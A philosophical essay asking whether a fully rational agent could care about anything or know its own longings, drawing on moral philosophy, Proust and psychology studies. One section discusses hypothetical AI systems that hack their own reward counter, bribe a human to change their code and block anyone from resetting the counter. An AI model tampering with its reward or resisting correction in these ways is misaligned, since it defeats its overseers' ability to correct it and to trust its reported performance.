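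The diabetic boy's father risks both kinds of harm. Wrongly believing that his son is ill would cause him some needless worry, but if he wrongly believes that his son is well, the boy may die. When he explains the symptoms away, he is giving too much weight to his own distress. If he gave the boy's safety the weight a caring father would, he would take him to a doctor on quite weak evidence, and he could do so without believing that the boy is ill.

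In his essay *On sincerity*, Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about being serious. A friend excitedly announces that he is going to start a company to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but he has not tried to learn anything about the technology. Carlsmith thinks the friend lacks a certain quality of attention. He also contrasts *actually* asking a question with going through the motions. Someone who actually asks whether to leave a job is willing to find out that the answer is yes, and to change her life accordingly. By the same test, a father who asks himself whether his son is ill, but has already ruled out one of the answers, isn't really asking.

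Van Leeuwen argues that people who deceive themselves also become worse at telling what they can change. This answers a possible defense of useful self-deception, that people should deceive themselves only about what they can't change. The parent still needs to notice any new symptom after she has agreed to the treatment, even if believing that her child will certainly recover seems harmless by then. Noticing a symptom might threaten that belief. Facts that make no difference to one decision may also matter to the next.

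People can also deceive themselves about their own conduct. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler thought this especially dangerous, because it lets people treat others cruelly without sensing that they are doing wrong. Adam Smith compared someone who examines his own faults to a surgeon whose hand doesn't tremble when he operates on himself. A mother who is sure that she is patient may never notice that her daughter has become afraid of her temper, and however devoted she is, she won't apologise for something she doesn't believe she does.

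Self-deceived people can still care. The diabetic boy's father does, and he would probably be devastated to learn what he had missed. Nor does caring require constant self-examination. Carlsmith warns that worrying about one's own sincerity can draw attention away from the world, and the father owes that attention to his son. But if self-deception were part of caring, caring would give people strong reasons to get rid of part of itself.

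### What helps people care and what caring requires

Self-deception probably helps some people stay committed. The visitor who confessed to Epictetus that he had run away from his sick daughter might have stayed to comfort her if he had convinced himself that she would recover. But her mother and her nurse apparently stayed, and nothing in the story suggests that they had to deceive themselves to do it.

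Proving step 2 would require showing that *nobody* could have stayed without an illusion. Studies of positive illusions usually report averages, as the studies of couples did, so they can't show that.

Even if every human needed some self-deception to keep caring, the self-deception would not have to be part of caring. People also need sleep to keep caring. Most parents become irritable and then indifferent after enough nights without it, and perhaps nobody could care about anything for a year without sleeping. We don't conclude that sleep is part of love, or that a creature that never slept could not love anyone. Similarly, a parent who never became discouraged by bad odds would not need an illusion to keep her going.

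## Whether full rationality would leave anything to care about

A parent might judge the odds correctly, never become discouraged, and still stop caring. She might ask why her child's recovery should matter at all, find no answer, and decide that her concern has no basis. A more rational being might do the same with every concern it had. This second argument for the necessity claim assumes that a fully rational agent keeps a concern only if something warrants it, and that in the end nothing warrants any concern. It doesn't depend on odds or self-deception, so it could succeed even if step 2 is false.

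### Hume and his popularisers

The philosopher David Hume thought that reasoning tells people what is true and how to get what they want, but can't by itself make them want anything. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell quotes Hume's famous illustration that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose useless means, but a mother who wants her child to live makes neither mistake.

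If Hume is right, a rational agent can keep basic concerns that nothing warrants, because no reasoning could support them and she isn't at fault for lacking that support. But an agent who wanted nothing would not be irrational either. Hume's theory therefore allows a fully rational agent to care but doesn't imply that she will.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends Hume for a general audience in Nautilus' *It's Not Irrational to Party Like It's 1999* (2021). He responds to a philosophy professor in Tom Stoppard's play *Jumpers*, who says that if rationality decided what was allowed to exist, the world would be one gigantic field of soya beans. Pinker answers that nobody is irrational for keeping a garden or looking after stray dogs. Even the soya beans would be pointless unless someone wanted people to be fed. In his view, people have to use reasoning to settle conflicts between their wants,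 such as wanting both cheesecake and good health. That can mean giving up one want for another, but it wouldn't leave a person wanting nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, applies a similar idea to emotions in *Feeling Rational*. He calls an emotion irrational if it rests on beliefs that are mistaken or badly formed. If a hot iron is coming towards your face and you think it is cool, your calm is irrational. He adds that people's feelings may become stronger when they stop denying painful facts. The father who explained away his son's diabetes would be much more afraid if he reasoned better.

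One reader of the essay objects that beliefs alone don't determine what a person feels. Yudkowsky says he would be happy to learn that his dead brother was alive, but someone whose brother was an escaped murderer might not be. The objection seems right, and it shows that Yudkowsky's test rules out little. The test can rule out fear of an iron that is actually cool, but not a dislike of being burned.

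Other writers on the same forum judge feelings by their usefulness. *Rational feelings* discusses someone who is happy about losing a job and wonders if that is rational. She could be asking whether her happiness is accurate or whether it serves her values. A rational agent might well get rid of feelings that don't serve its values, but it needs values to make that judgment.

### Ends that reason requires

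Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume, thought that reason gives people some of their ends. He argued that every rational being is an end in itself, which nobody may treat merely as a means, and that everyone must make other people's happiness one of their ends. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a kind man whose own troubles have destroyed his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. This man resembles the dutiful nurse more than a loving parent, but he does have ends, and Kant thinks he would be wrong to give them up.

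Christine Korsgaard develops Kant's view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can't act without treating something as a reason, and that their reasons come from how they see themselves, for instance as someone's mother or friend. A mother may question whether being a mother matters, but she needs reasons as long as she has to decide what to do. Korsgaard concludes that she must at least value herself as a being who acts for reasons, and then argues that she must value other people on the same grounds. Critics often reject this second step, since a person might value her own capacity to act for reasons only because it is hers. Even without that step, someone who asks whether she has good reason to go on caring still has at least one end, because she wants to act on good reasons.

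Derek Parfit thinks that some ends are irrational even when they rest on no false belief. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will regret the choice. Parfit thinks he is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

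Sharon Street has defended a man of this sort. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell discusses Street's example of Indy, whose mind changes every Tuesday so that he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Chappell argues that Indy seems reasonable because pain doesn't make him *suffer* on Tuesdays. Suppose a machine could make Indy suffer intensely on a Tuesday, perhaps by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If he would rather suffer moderately on a real Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the machine, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

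If Parfit is right, reasoning can show that an agent's ends are mistaken. His example doesn't support the argument that reasoning would get rid of all ends, though, because the man in it goes wrong by caring too little and would become more rational by caring about Tuesdays too. Chappell points out that the man could also become consistent by ceasing to care about any future agony, but that this would make his error worse. Parfit held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they want now. He also thought people could reasonably care about others more than themselves. In one of his examples, he chooses a painful death to save several people, though he knows he would feel no remorse if he let them die.

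### The step back

In "The Absurd" (1971), Thomas Nagel gives the best-known account of how every concern can come to look arbitrary. People take their lives seriously, but they can also step back and watch themselves with the detached amazement of someone watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. A mother gets up at three in the morning to give her child medicine because she wants the child to live. If she asks why that matters, she can soon appeal only to the concern she was trying to justify. For Nagel, life is absurd because people can see this and still can't stop taking their lives seriously.

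Nagel rejects some simpler arguments for the same conclusion. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replies that if so, by the same token, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also denies that every justification needs a further one. It is reasonable to stop a child from putting his hand on a hot stove, and we don't have to show that this serves a larger purpose.

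Nagel also denies that stepping back reveals anything more important that makes our concerns look small. We only notice that we can't defend our standards without relying on them. He points out that the same is true of beliefs. Nobody can prove that the world is not a dream without trusting some experience or reasoning. If a rational agent had to give up everything it couldn't justify from outside, it would have to give up its beliefs too, including the belief that its concerns are arbitrary. But a fully rational agent believes in proportion to its evidence, so it must have a way of weighing evidence that it didn't first justify from outside. It is hard to see why it should hold its concerns to a stricter standard.

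Nagel suggests that people return to their ordinary lives with irony rather than with despair or heroic defiance. Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, finds this odd, because if nothing matters, there is no reason to prefer irony. By the same argument, there would be no reason to become indifferent.

### If nothing really matters

An *error theorist* makes a bolder claim than Nagel. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that when people make moral judgements they claim to describe objective values, and that there are no such values, so the judgements are false. Most error theorists stop at morality, which would leave the mother's love alone. Kahane considers what would follow if the theory covered every kind of value:

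1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.

Therefore nothing matters. Kahane doesn't claim that both premises are true, but he notes that different philosophers have argued well for each.

This conclusion gives nobody a reason to despair, because if nothing is bad, then that fact isn't bad either. Kahane quotes Thomas Hardy's Tess, who asks, "If all were only vanity, who would mind it?" The conclusion also gives nobody a reason to stop caring. If no reasons exist, the mother has no more reason to stay in bed than to get up and give the medicine.

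The argument can still threaten caring, because emotions represent their objects as good or bad. The mother's fear represents her child's death as bad. If nothing is bad, her fear doesn't fit its object, and a fully rational agent wouldn't feel it, since such an agent has only fitting emotions. The Stoics applied this argument to death and illness, and a thorough error theorist can apply it to everything. A fully rational mother would also have to give up the belief that her child is valuable, and on Scheffler's account of valuing, she would then no longer count as valuing the child.

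This argument is serious, but it works only on some theories of caring. Frankfurt thinks that caring requires neither emotions nor a belief about value, so on his view the mother could give up both and still care. A toddler who is upset by his mother's tears also seems to care about her, though he presumably has no theory of objective value that could turn out to be false.

The argument also requires the agent to be sure that nothing matters, which the state of the debate hardly justifies. Suppose the mother has a credence of 0.9 that nothing matters and 0.1 that her child's welfare matters in the ordinary way. In the earlier example, a mild treatment had an expected benefit of 5 units and a burden of 3. She now multiplies both by 0.1, which gives 0.5 and 0.3, so the treatment is still worth trying. The harsh treatment is still not worth trying, because its burden of 20 becomes 2, which exceeds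 the benefit of 0.5. However strongly she suspects that nothing matters, her suspicion doesn't change which choice is best, because if nothing matters she can't choose wrongly.

Other philosophers deny that things have to matter objectively to matter. R. M. Hare had a young Swiss guest who read Albert Camus and despaired because he thought nothing mattered. Hare told him that people who say something matters are expressing concern about it, so we should always ask whose concern it is. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and cheered up. Frankfurt similarly says that caring about things makes them important to us. Parfit thought that Hare had missed the point and should have reminded his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter.

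Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason to side with Hare and Frankfurt. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. For example, ancestors who looked after their children had more descendants, whether or not children were objectively valuable. If values existed independently of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them. A defender of independent values could reply that our ancestors survived because they could detect these values, but Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one, that caring for children kept the children alive. She concludes that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value.

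A mother who learned all this might wonder whether her love for her child was a mistake produced by natural selection. On Street's view it wasn't, because her love was never supposed to detect a value that existed before anyone valued anything. The view has the unwelcome implication that a perfectly consistent person who valued only cruelty would have reason to be cruel. Parfit regarded views like Street's as close to nihilism. Sepielli, in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, reports Larry Temkin's reply that there are many possibilities between values as robust as Parfit wanted and no values at all. The mother may need only one of these weaker kinds of value to be right that her child's death would be terrible.

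### A pill that removes love

Suppose a doctor offers the mother a pill that would make her stop loving her child. She would no longer be afraid. If she is rational, she predicts what will happen if she takes it and judges the result by what she wants now. She wants her child to recover, and after taking the pill she wouldn't bother to give the medicine, so she refuses. She knows she would be content afterwards, but that counts in the pill's favor only as much as she now values her own contentment.

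In Yudkowsky's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would usually protect its goals for the same reason. By this reasoning, a rational agent deliberately gives up a concern only if doing so serves something else it wants. When the mother sees that she can't justify her love to an outsider, she hasn't found anything she would gain by losing it.

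Because she loves her child, the mother would take the pill if a kidnapper threatened to kill the child unless she did. The father whose child has rejected him, and who wishes he cared less, might take it to end his own pain. A rational agent might therefore give up some of its cares, but only for the sake of something it still wanted.

A harder objection is that people don't always choose what happens to their concerns. Mackie observed that losing the belief in objective values can cause "a decay of subjective concern", at least for a while. Kahane thinks that if common assumptions about human psychology are right, people who fully believed that nothing matters would change dramatically, and he argues that this gives us reason to avoid believing it. But when the evidence supports a belief, avoiding it because of its effects is close to self-deception. If the evidence showed that nothing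 matters, and if believing this always destroyed caring, then only people who resisted the evidence could go on caring, and the necessity claim would be true. Neither condition is close to being established. Mackie, who rejected objective values, thought their absence was no good reason to abandon our concerns.

### Agents that want only reward

Some people expect that a very intelligent machine would find an easy way out of its goals. Nick Bostrom's thought experiment describes an AI system that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, reports the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's joking answer that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function, the part that scores how well it is doing. Bach named this "theorem" after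 the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The post takes it to mean that the machine would drug itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. It also quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever machines work out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it.

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post meant to consider the argument fairly, describes how such a machine might bribe a human to change its code, or aim gamma rays at its own memory to set its score to the maximum. According to the argument, any machine capable of killing everyone to make paperclips could find an easier trick of this kind.

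Whether a machine would want to tamper with its own counter depends on its goal. Suppose it can either make a million paperclips or make none and alter its counter to show a billion. If it wants paperclips, it will make them, because altering the counter would produce none. It refuses to tamper for the same reason that the mother refuses the pill. A machine that reasons equally well but wants only a high number on the counter will alter it.

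Bach's remark therefore applies only to machines that want the reward signal itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can also teach an agent to want other things, though people often describe it as producing agents that want reward. Looking after a baby is often rewarding, and this probably helps parents become attached, yet few parents would accept a drug that gave them the same warm feeling while the baby went hungry. Addicts sometimes do neglect their children for a drug, but people don't generally attribute this to unusual rationality.

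Even the machine that wants only reward still has one goal after it hacks its reward counter. It wants the number to stay high, so it has a reason to stop anyone from resetting the counter, and it would refuse a pill that removed its desire for reward. Becoming more intelligent didn't make it stop caring about paperclips for their own sake, because it never cared about them that way.

### Love as a commitment

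The arguments so far show only that a rational agent can keep the cares it has. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that people can also be better off for having emotions that override their calculations. In one example, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. To get it back, the owner would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If the thief knows that the owner always follows his financial interest, he can steal it safely. But if he knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court despite the loss, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner keeps both the briefcase and his earnings.

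Pinker's essay in Nautilus applies the same reasoning to love. People hesitate to commit to a partner who might leave when someone better comes along. A lover can reassure them by showing that he didn't choose them by comparing merits, and so wouldn't be moved by someone else's. Pinker also describes the dangers of being unable to back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly locking his steering wheel, unless the other driver locks his at the same moment.

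Suppose Ann is deciding whether to give up her job and start a family with Ben. If they stay single, each has a life worth 40 units. If they start a family and Ben stays, each has a life worth 60. Ben has a 30 per cent chance of later meeting someone he would be happier with. If he then leaves, his life will be worth 80 and Ann's −40. Ann would never leave, and she can tell what sort of person Ben is.

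| What Ben would do if he met someone else | What Ann expects from starting a family | What Ann decides | What Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−40) = 30 | stays single | 40 |
| Stay, because he loves her | 60 | starts a family | 60 |

A selfish Ben would do best if he could fool Ann, since he would then expect 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 units. Frank therefore thinks that emotions can work as commitments only if their signs are hard to fake. If Ann can tell that Ben is selfish, he loses 20 units because he can't be trusted.

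Now suppose that Ben loves Ann and meets someone else, but stays with Ann even though he would gain 20 units by leaving. Staying looks irrational if we count only his own welfare, but Ann would lose 100 units if he left, and he cares about her. If he gives her welfare more than a fifth of the weight he gives his own, staying is the better choice by his own values. He can admit that he would be happier with the other woman, so he needs no false belief about her or about Ann. Pinker calls this kind of love irrational, but by his own account of Hume, it is only involuntary. Ben didn't choose to love Ann because it would benefit him, and he would probably have failed if he had tried.

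Commitments don't always supply a reason of this kind. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a fortune tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink something tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and since you know this tonight, it is hard to form the intention. Chappell (2009) considers the suggestion that promising yourself to drink it would give you a new reason to do so. It isn't obvious that the promise would still matter once you had the money. Ben is in a better position, because Ann will still be there when he is tempted to leave, and she will still have a great deal to lose.

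Parfit describes a case in which someone does have to become irrational. He adapts it from Thomas Schelling, who studied threats and bargaining. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and even if the robber gets the gold, he may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and so asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best choice is to run away.

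Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but he denies that this makes the man's behaviour under the drug rational. David Gauthier argued instead that if a disposition is rational to adopt, so are the actions that come from it. Even on Parfit's stricter view, Ben's love isn't irrational, because Ben can think clearly and still want to stay with Ann. The drugged man asks for what he would least want if he were thinking clearly. He was thinking clearly when he took the drug, though, and he took it because he loved his children.

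## Whether a rational agent could know its deepest longings

A rational agent might keep its concerns and still not know all of them. People are often slow to notice that they are in love, or that they have spent ten years in the wrong career. According to step 4 of the argument, agents discover their deepest longings only through irrational hopes, fears and dreams. A perfectly rational machine has none of these, so on this view it could not discover what it most deeply wanted. The best case for this claim comes from a novel.

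### Marcel and Albertine

Early in Marcel Proust's *The Sweet Cheat Gone* (first published in French in 1925), the narrator, whom readers usually call Marcel, lies in bed analysing his feelings for Albertine, who lives with him in Paris. He compares the mediocre pleasures she gives him with the richer ones she keeps him from, and concludes that he no longer loves her. Then his servant Françoise tells him that Albertine has gone. His anguish is so sharp that he thinks he can't bear it for long, and he realises that what he had thought meant nothing to him was the only thing in his life.

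Martha Nussbaum builds an account of self-knowledge on this scene in *Love's Knowledge* (1988), which The Marginalian's *How Do You Know That You Love Somebody?* (2017) quotes at length. She argues that Marcel could not find out whether he loved Albertine by adding up pleasures and drawbacks. That method assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another, but people who love someone accept no substitute. The method is also comforting, because a man who thinks he can replace everything has little to fear. Nussbaum therefore regards intellectual scrutiny as a way of escaping love as well as a poor way of detecting it. Marcel had also grown so used to having Albertine nearby that he no longer felt how much he needed her.

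Marcel can learn from his anguish because he did not produce it to comfort himself. Nussbaum compares it to what the Stoics called a *cataleptic impression*, one so forceful that a person cannot doubt it comes from something real. She makes the stronger claim that, if the comparison is exact, Marcel's suffering is part of his love, and having it is part of knowing that he loves Albertine. On this view, he does not infer his love from his suffering, as a doctor infers measles from a rash, and he could not have gained the same knowledge without pain.

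This is a good criticism of the way Marcel reasoned, but a rational person need not measure love by pleasure. Marcel could have asked what he would give up to keep Albertine. Soon after she leaves, he is ready to give her aunt half his fortune to get her back.

### How far to trust anguish

Nussbaum doubts that Marcel's suffering proves he loves Albertine. He feels a gap in himself, but he can suffer alone without learning anything about her, so Nussbaum asks whether this is really love *of Albertine*. She also thinks that people alternate between loving and denying that they love, so someone in pain sees only half of the pattern. She compares such a person to a sea creature, which cannot know the sea as well as an animal that also lives on land.

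In *Sloughs of despond, mountains of joy*, van Fraassen (2008) recalls a more general objection from the ancient Sceptics, that an impression can be irresistible and still be false. The Sceptic Carneades gave such impressions some weight but wanted people to test them against their other impressions, as a court tests a witness.

An experiment by Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron (1974) illustrates the danger. A woman interviewed men on either a swaying bridge high above a canyon or a low, solid one, and offered them her phone number. Nine of the 18 men who took it on the high bridge later called her, compared with two of the 16 on the low bridge. Dutton and Aron concluded that some of the men had mistaken fear for attraction. The numbers are small, and adventurous men may have been more likely to choose the high bridge, but people can clearly be wrong about why their hearts are pounding.

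Marcel could also be wrong about what his anguish reveals. He had moved Albertine into his apartment partly out of jealousy, to supervise her, as Kubala (2016) explains in *Love and Transience in Proust*. His anguish shows that he wants her back, but he could want that without caring about her for her own sake. Nussbaum and Rae Langton both read the novel as presenting love as a relation with oneself. Kubala replies that Marcel knows a good deal about Albertine, such as her habit of using one action to please several people, and that he says elsewhere that love sharpens our ability to make distinctions. But a jealous man may also be observant, so Marcel's knowledge doesn't show that he cares about her.

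Even if his anguish is reliable, it is the wrong kind of state for step 4, which requires *irrational* hopes, fears or dreams. If Marcel loves Albertine, he has suffered a real loss, and his grief fits it. He learns from this grief what he wants, and then uses irrational hopes to dull it. He tells himself that she will be back that evening, that she doesn't mean a word of her farewell letter, and that she only wants him to marry her. He describes such thoughts as sedatives for his wound.

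Not everyone needs a shock like Marcel's. Nussbaum contrasts him with a woman in Ann Beattie's story "Learning to Fall", who spends a day in New York, meets a former lover, and gradually admits more of what she feels. The title refers to her friend Ruth, who is learning in a dance class to fall by slowly loosening her knees. Van Fraassen thinks that even sudden insights last only if people absorb them gradually. The woman has to stop resisting what she feels, which doesn't require her to believe anything against the evidence.

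### Huckleberry Finn and Emily

Feelings can also be more accurate than a person's considered judgement. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave escape is theft. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask who is on his raft, he lies to protect Jim. He then scolds himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

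Arpaly (2003) argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* that people can act rationally against their own best judgement, even when they don't know what is moving them. In her reading, Huck Finn has spent so much time with Jim that he responds to him as a fellow human being, though he has never explicitly concluded that Jim is one. According to *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), she thinks people deserve praise when they respond to what actually makes an action right, which Huck does even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

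Philosophers disagree about how to describe Huck Finn. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) argues for moral incapacity, in which case Huck would resemble the mother in Frankfurt's example, who finds that she can't give up her child. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* criticises a popular family of views on which our conduct can reveal what we truly care about, even when we don't know that we care about it. But on either Arpaly's reading or the incapacity reading, Huck could learn from his own lie that he cares about Jim.

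Another of Arpaly's examples is closer to an unrecognised longing. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she becomes restless and sad for good reasons, since the work doesn't suit her talents or temperament. One day she quits on impulse. She thinks she is being irrational, but Arpaly says she is acting more rationally than if she had stayed.

In both cases the feelings are right and the judgement is wrong. If Huck reasoned better, he would conclude that he ought to protect Jim, and he would have no conflict to learn from. A more rational Emily would notice her misery earlier and ask what was causing it. These stories support the claim that people sometimes learn what they want from feelings they did not reason their way into, but they don't show that those feelings have to be irrational.

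### Dreams and invented stories

Step 4 also mentions dreams. Sigmund Freud argued in *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) that dreams fulfil wishes, often wishes so unwelcome that they appear only in disguise. In one of his simplest examples, his 19-month-old daughter Anna, who had gone without food for a day because she had been sick, called out in her sleep for strawberries, omelette and pudding. Most adult dreams are less obvious, and an interpreter who can always appeal to a disguise could find a wish in a dream of failing an exam as easily as in a dream of passing it. In 1920 Freud accepted that recurring dreams of a terrible accident are an exception to his theory.

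There is better evidence that dreams reflect what has been on people's minds. Daniel Wegner, Richard Wenzlaff and Megan Kozak (2004) had students choose someone they knew and spend five minutes before bed writing down their thoughts. Those who had to try not to think about the person dreamed about them more. This happened whether or not the students were attracted to the person. So although the result resembles Freud's theory that suppressed wishes return at night, suppressing a thought may be enough to bring it back without any longing.

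Dreams are also easy to overinterpret. Marie-Thérèse Saurat and colleagues (2011) compared the dreams of 15 people with paraplegia and 15 healthy people, and found that the two groups dreamed of walking about equally often. So although people who can't walk often dream of walking, those dreams may not express a wish to walk.

Waking fantasy is more informative. Psychologists sometimes show people an ambiguous picture, ask them to invent a story about it, and count themes such as achievement or friendship. David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger (1989) argued that these stories reveal motives that people don't report when asked. In their view, the stories are better at predicting what people do of their own accord over the years, and questionnaires are better at predicting what they choose when a situation makes the choice explicit. Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss (2014)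 combined many such studies and found a correlation of only about 0.13 between the two measures. For example, a man might say that success matters most to him but keep writing stories about friendship. The low correlation could also mean that one of the measures is poor. But even if the stories do reveal motives, they don't support step 4, because people can invent a story without believing it.

### Asking what is worth wanting

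Richard Moran, who criticised Frankfurt's argument about importance, thinks people usually know their own minds without looking for evidence about themselves. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not at your past behaviour. Similarly, you can often answer "Do I want this?" by considering whether it is worth wanting. You then make up your mind, which is partly why you want it. Moran contrasts this with someone who learns from a therapist that he resents his brother, but can see nothing to resent. He may accept that the therapist is right, but he knows about his resentment only as he might know about another person's.

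Moran doesn't claim that his method always works. Some desires, such as hunger, just come over people, and others persist when people see no reason for them. He thinks rationality requires our desires to match our judgements about what is worth wanting, though they often don't. If Emily considers whether a doctorate is worth having, she will report a desire that her misery contradicts. But the more closely someone's desires follow her judgement, the more reliable Moran's method is, so a fully rational agent should be unusually good at using it, which is awkward for the blindness claim.

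Even a rational agent, though, can't always learn what it longs for by this method. A student may judge that medicine and music are equally worth a lifetime's work, yet long only for music. She hasn't misjudged the value of either. To learn which one she longs for, she has to consider how she reacts to them.

Krista Lawlor, in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), thinks people often have to infer what they want. In her example, a mother wondering whether she wants another child notices that she lingers over her son's baby clothes and keeps remembering holding him as a newborn. She infers that she does want another child, but she may only miss the years when her son was small. She could test this by looking after a friend's baby for a weekend and seeing whether she still wants another child after the broken nights. This is ordinary reasoning from evidence, and it doesn't require an irrational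 hope.

Both methods are harder to use when people want something whose value they don't yet understand. Agnes Callard calls the pursuit of such a value *aspiration*. For example, a student who hardly enjoys classical music may take a course in it because she suspects she is missing something. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that we can't explain learning to value something new as a way of satisfying values we already have. The student is acting for the sake of a value she only partly grasps, so she can't say exactly what she is looking for until she has learned to hear the music properly.

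The student relies on a hope that she can't fully justify, but this need not support step 4. She can think it quite likely that the music has something to offer, since people she trusts love it, and still be unsure whether she will come to love it too. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* reports Callard's similar view of people who decide to become parents. They imagine the life, spend time with children, and change gradually, rather than taking a blind leap. Callard thinks people can act rationally at each stage even though they don't yet fully understand what they are aiming at.

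*Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no desire for it. If the music student is like that, she can't be blind to her longing for music at the start, because she doesn't have one yet, and she may notice it as it develops.

### Using feelings and fantasies as evidence

Marcel can learn from his anguish without treating it as infallible. Suppose that after analysing his feelings he has a credence of 0.1 that he loves Albertine. He thinks pain like this is four times as likely if he loves her as if he is merely used to her, so his odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31. After a month he is still in pain. He considers this twelve times as likely if he loves her, because a broken habit should have stopped hurting by then. His odds are now 48:9, a probability of about 0.84. These invented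 figures illustrate how he could test his anguish as Carneades recommended.

In Proust, Marcel similarly says that the intellect is not the best instrument for grasping the truth, but that this is all the more reason to *begin* with it. With experience, we use the intellect to recognize that other powers do better, and then rely on them "upon reasoned grounds". A person who trusts his anguish because such feelings have proved right before is not being irrational.

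Fantasies can be evidence in the same way. An accountant who keeps daydreaming about running a lighthouse needn't believe he ever will. He may conclude that he longs for solitude, or perhaps only for a holiday. Dreams are a slightly harder case, because a dreamer seems to believe that she is flying or that her dead father is alive. Some philosophers think she only imagines these things, in which case a fully rational agent could have such dreams. If she does believe them, a fully rational agent could not have such dreams, but it could still daydream.

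Step 4 also leaves out what an agent can learn about her longings from other people. Friends often see that someone is in love before he does. If Emily's friends told her that she became cheerful whenever she talked about leaving chemistry, she could learn from them what she wanted.

### Whether both conclusions can be true

If the necessity claim is true, no fully rational agent can care, so the machine in the blindness claim must have longings that don't come from caring. But if the machine can have deep longings, then longing doesn't require irrationality, and we need a reason to think that caring does.

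Marcel may long to have Albertine back while caring very little about her for her own sake. A machine might similarly long for things without caring about them, which would make the two claims consistent. But a defender would still have to explain why a rational agent can have deep longings but no concern for anyone else. Step 2 doesn't explain this, since even a parent who knows the exact odds can be concerned for her child.

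The most charitable repair is to say that longings can exist without irrational hopes, fears or dreams, but agents can recognise them only through such states. A perfectly rational machine might then have longings but never have the states it needs to notice them.

Freud and Nussbaum both offer a reason why recognising a longing might require an irrational state, which is that people hide their wishes and needs from themselves, so the truth has to break through their defences. A fully rational agent doesn't deceive itself, so it has no such defences. Its lack of irrational states therefore doesn't show that it can't know its deepest longings.

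A longing might also stay hidden because nothing has yet brought it out. Proust's Marcel says that he could have thought about Albertine's departure for years without knowing what it would be like, since we imagine unknown situations by borrowing from familiar ones. Perhaps even a perfectly rational agent would have to lose something to learn how much it had wanted that thing. The agent might learn this too late, but it would learn it from a real loss and from grief that fitted the loss.

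A defender could also drop "irrational" and say that agents recognise their deepest longings only through *feelings*. *Love, Subjectivity, and Truth in Proust* (2023) argues that without love, care or concern, nothing in the world would stand out to us more than anything else. If so, a machine without feelings would lack a great deal of evidence about itself. This is more plausible than step 4, but the machine would lack that evidence however well or badly it reasoned, and fitting feelings would supply it.

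Even a machine without feelings could study its own choices and might find that it repeatedly gave up things it was supposed to want for something it had never listed among its goals. It could infer this from a record of its behaviour, as an observer would, without the ability to report on its own internal states that researchers have begun to test for in language models. If a supposed longing never affected the machine's choices, feelings or imagination, it would be hard to justify calling it a longing.

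## Whether a machine could care

According to the necessity claim, a perfectly rational machine could not care about anything. Many people who have never heard that argument also deny that machines care, but they usually say that a computer has no body, no feelings or nothing to lose. Engineers could make a hospital computer less rational by altering it to overestimate every patient's chance of recovery. This would bring it a step closer to caring if its rationality had been the obstacle, but it would not give the computer a body or feelings.

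### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains this with his example of translating "sheepishly" into German. A friend of his kept a rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that this takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed, which computers lack.

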